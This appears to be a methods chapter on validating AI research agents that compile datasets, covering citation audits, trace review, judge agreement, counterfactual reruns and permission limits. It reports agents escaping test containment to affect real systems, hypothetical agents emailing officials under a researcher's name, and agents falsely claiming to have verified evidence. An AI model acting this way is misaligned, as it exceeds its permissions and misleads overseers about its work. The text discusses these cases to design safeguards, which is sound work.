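Recent audits of AI citations find far more problems with the third question than with the first. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) used an LLM to compare claims with the pages cited for them. *MagTrace* (2026) is closer to dataset construction, because its agent collects the magnetic properties of materials from scientific papers.

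| Study | Problem | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Link does not open | 5–18%, depending on the system |
| Rao and colleagues | No archived trace that the page ever existed | 3–13% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Page does not support the claim | 23–61% for 11 commercial models |
| *MagTrace* | Paper's abstract contradicts the claim | 7% for the full agent, 5% with one search, 17% with no search |

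Rao and colleagues conclude that agents which search in many steps invent more of their links than models with a simple search function do (10.7% against 4.8%). Most of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, so the comparison is weak evidence about multi-step search in general. Some of the links counted as invented may also have led to real pages that disappeared before the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saved them.

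Dead links are easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker, the share of dead links fell below 1%. The smaller gpt-5-nano also ran the checker, but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged.

Unsupported claims are harder to prevent. The commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested nearly always linked to a working page on the right subject, but the page often did not support the claim. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for datasets, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge counted doubtful claims as unsupported. A pipeline that saves a quotation with each value as it reads the page avoids the first problem.

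Errors in values and errors in citations can occur independently. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that dated the end of a competition inquiry to February 2024 and cited a real government page, which gave 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for a company takeover but cited a page that had apparently never existed. Values and citations therefore need separate checks.

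The checker also needs identifying details, such as the official's ministry or birth year. Given only the quotation and the value, a checker would approve the shipping executive's profile.

Checks should use the page as the agent received it, because the live page may have changed. Hirsch and colleagues took the page text from the run's log and discarded any cited address that the system had never retrieved. The second step would catch an agent that cites a plausible page from memory.

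A separate model call can do some of this rereading. Afonso and colleagues planned such a stage but did not run it. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) offers some evidence of how well it might work. Six recent systems judged whether earlier papers had already studied a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a supplied paper came close to the question. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Removing the claims they rejected would raise the share of correct claims from 32% to 64%.

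### Reading the trace

A reader of the full trace can look for mistakes that neither the value nor its citation reveals. *SGR-Bench* (2026) sorted 176 search runs by hand, and *DRNOISE* (2026) examined how agents came to accept planted false answers. Their categories carry over to the biographies:

| What to look for | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong part of a source | The agent opens the right gazette but uses a list from another year |
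| Misread page | It takes the date of publication for the date of appointment |
| Unfinished lead | It learns which gazette issue has the appointment but never opens it |
| Faulty final assembly | It finds both posts and swaps their dates |
| Ignored contradiction | It keeps a date after reading a page that refutes it |

Some apparent failures are not caused by the agent. Before examining 1,674 search runs scored as wrong, the annotators for *SearchAuditor* (2026) set aside cases where the answer differed from the reference only in format, the question was ambiguous, the reference was out of date, or the trace was incomplete. They also set aside runs in which the decisive evidence never reached the agent, for instance because the search service returned nothing. In such runs, a reviewer cannot tell from the trace alone whether that evidence existed.

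A trace can also show that an agent reached the right answer by an unsound process. In an example from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an agent named the correct essay but wrongly stated that it had independently verified every clue. Many model judges reported no error, apparently because the answer was right. *trajectory-judge* (2026) instructs judges given the whole trace to count a right answer reached the wrong way as a failure.

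Such an answer still counts as correct when the researcher estimates the dataset's error rate, but it suggests that the agent may get other units wrong. For example, an agent that finds nothing about military service and enters "never served" is right about most officials, but its trace shows that it had no evidence.

### How well judges agree with people

In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled errors in the same traces. Kappa was 0.47 between the two people and averaged 0.54 between the model and each person, so the model did about as well as a human annotator on a task where human annotators often disagree. Hirsch and colleagues' categories were clearer, with a kappa of 0.71 between people and 0.62 between the researchers' method and the settled human labels. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), Krippendorff's alpha between model judges and people averaged 0.73 on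 the development traces and 0.67 on the test traces.

The judge's reliability depends on what it has to decide. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, found no judge errors on whether the agent had tapped or swiped something, but error rates of 13% to 16% on questions such as whether it had summarised a text correctly. Software can usually check taps and swipes from the log, so the judge is left with the questions it answers least reliably. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) also warns that agents are sometimes labelled as inventing a fact when they have only reported a failed tool call.

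A high percentage can hide near-total disagreement about the cases that matter. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a fixed rule with an LLM judge on whether 1,917 answers rested on tool results. They agreed on 77.6%, but kappa was only 0.09. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, so random verdicts at these rates would have agreed on

0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 75%

of them. The figures also imply that only about 2.5% of the answers passed both checks.

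### The study of AI scientists

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required carrying out a procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required forming and testing hypotheses, for example to identify unknown ions in a solution. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two agent designs.

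To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments to an answer. In a second pass, the model linked related steps, for instance evidence to the judgment it informed. Software then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns, such as evidence with no link to any later step, which counts as ignored, or a hypothesis with no link to a test, which counts as untested.

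| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent ignores evidence it has gathered | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
| It revises a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one trace, the agent obtained 20 candidate molecules, including the right one, then guessed at structures without checking the list. In another, it noted that a simulated spectrum ruled out its hypothesis but still submitted it as its final answer.

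Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that tests of final answers cannot detect such failures, and that the process does not justify the results. The examples support their concern, but the 68% figure is a poor measure of how often agents reason badly. Ignored evidence was most common in the procedural tasks (82%), where leading agents came close to perfect scores when they had enough guidance. It was also more common with Claude (81%) than with GPT-OSS (35%), although Claude performed best. A trace is counted as ignoring evidence if it contains even one unused result, so an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to be counted. Many results in a routine procedure also need no follow-up.

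The agreement figures need similar care. Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces. They agreed with each other on 92.6% of the labels and with the model on 95.7%, but their kappa was only 0.067. Because the experts accepted nearly every label, the researchers also report a statistic that adjusts for such imbalance:

PABAK = 2 × agreement − 1 = 2 × 0.926 − 1 ≈ 0.85.

With two categories, this formula only restates the percentage on another scale. Four of the six kappas between pairs of experts were slightly below zero, which means the experts rarely objected to the same labels. The review shows that people found the model's labels acceptable, but not that they would have chosen the same labels without seeing the model's. The human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* did not see the judge's output, which makes for a stronger test.

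### When the written reasoning is not the real reason

A more basic objection to trace review is that the written reasoning may not show what produced the answer. Pan and colleagues warn that a trace can be unfaithful to how the agent reached a conclusion, even a correct one. For example, an agent may answer from memory that Verel took office in 2014, but write that it found the date in his CV, which it never opened.

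The objection applies to the model's explanations, but software records much of the trace, including which pages the agent opened, what text came back, and whether this happened before the value appeared. *DRNOISE* uses only the returned text to judge what an agent had the evidence to know. If no returned page mentions 2014, the agent guessed, remembered or inferred the date, whatever explanation it gave. Even if a page mentions 2014, the agent may have relied on something else.

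To find out which step determined the outcome, the researcher has to change a step and rerun the ones after it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises methods that define the decisive error as the step whose correction would change the outcome, but then have a model guess that outcome from the log. *DoVer* (2025) instead keeps the steps before the suspected error, edits the suspected step and continues the run from there.

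Because agents vary from run to run, researchers need to repeat the unedited version too. Suppose they restart Verel's run ten times with the shipping executive's profile removed and ten times with it left in. If nine of the edited runs and three of the unedited ones end with the right career, removing the profile raises the success rate by about 60 percentage points. *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that in such tests, a correction can work even if it isn't made where the failure began. Here, the original mistake may have been an overly broad search that brought up the profile.

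### Actions beyond the dataset

The sixth condition for trusting a validation score is that the system produces only the label. An agent that can write, send or publish does not meet this condition. If it fails to find Verel's job for 2012 to 2014, it might email his former ministry under the researcher's name, or add an unsourced line to a public wiki page. The final dataset could still be entirely correct, and comparing it with reference labels would not reveal what the agent had done.

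Agents have taken much more serious actions in cybersecurity tests. Pan and colleagues cite accounts from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and others of agents that affected real systems after getting past their containment or by using the network access they had. The testers had reduced or disabled ordinary safeguards, so these cases are not evidence of how often a research agent would act this way. Pan and colleagues attribute the incidents to weak oversight of the test environment as well as to the agents' conduct.

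Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted account. Software that the agent cannot override has to enforce these limits. For example, an agent that collects biographies needs to search, read pages and write to one output folder, but it does not need an email account, saved passwords or permission to submit forms. If a source requires a login or a formal request, the agent can stop and ask a person. These limits also reduce the damage that instructions hidden in a web page can do.

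Limited permissions don't prevent every side effect, since thousands of page requests can overload a small archive's website. The researcher also needs an action log that records each request, its destination, the time and the result. The surrounding software should write this log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. The values have to be checked by sampling, but a simple program can scan every run for messages, uploads, new accounts or unexpected destinations, and a person can read the flagged cases. A sample of 200 runs could easily miss an action that occurs once in 5,000.

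### What to check again after a change

Apart from the new end-to-end score that any change to the pipeline requires, these checks are worth repeating:

| Change | Further checks |
|---|---|
| Model or model version | All stages that use the model, the citation audit, and a trial of its actions under the same permissions |
| Search tool | The search stage in each country or language, the citation audit, and leakage |
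| Prompt | The stage it controls and the format passed to the next stage |
| Codebook definition | The reference labels themselves, then coding and critique |
| Critic | Its decisions on both right and wrong values |
| Source list or blocked sites | Missed pages and gaps in each group of units, and the citation audit |
| New tool or permission | Its possible side effects and whether the log records them |
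| Model that judges traces | Its agreement with people on a fresh set of traces |

If the facts and the codebook have not changed, the old reference labels remain usable, so a retest may cost little more than the model fees. Testing both versions on the same units also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a new version corrects 12 of the old version's mistakes in a sample of 200 and makes five new ones. The net gain is seven units, with a standard error of about √(12 + 5), or 4.1 units, so the improvement could still be due to chance. After several retests, the final score should come from new units, as after prompt tuning.

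Published guidance supports this approach in general terms. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting each change and retesting the parts it affects. They also point to a draft method from NIST, the US standards agency, in which evaluators state their objectives, build tests for the context, take measurements and then question the evidence.

Horstmann and colleagues, drawing on their experience designing tests, recommend that domain experts help decide how large an error later analyses can tolerate, and that several people check the reference solutions. In their project, these checks uncovered bugs in the scientists' own software that peer review had missed.
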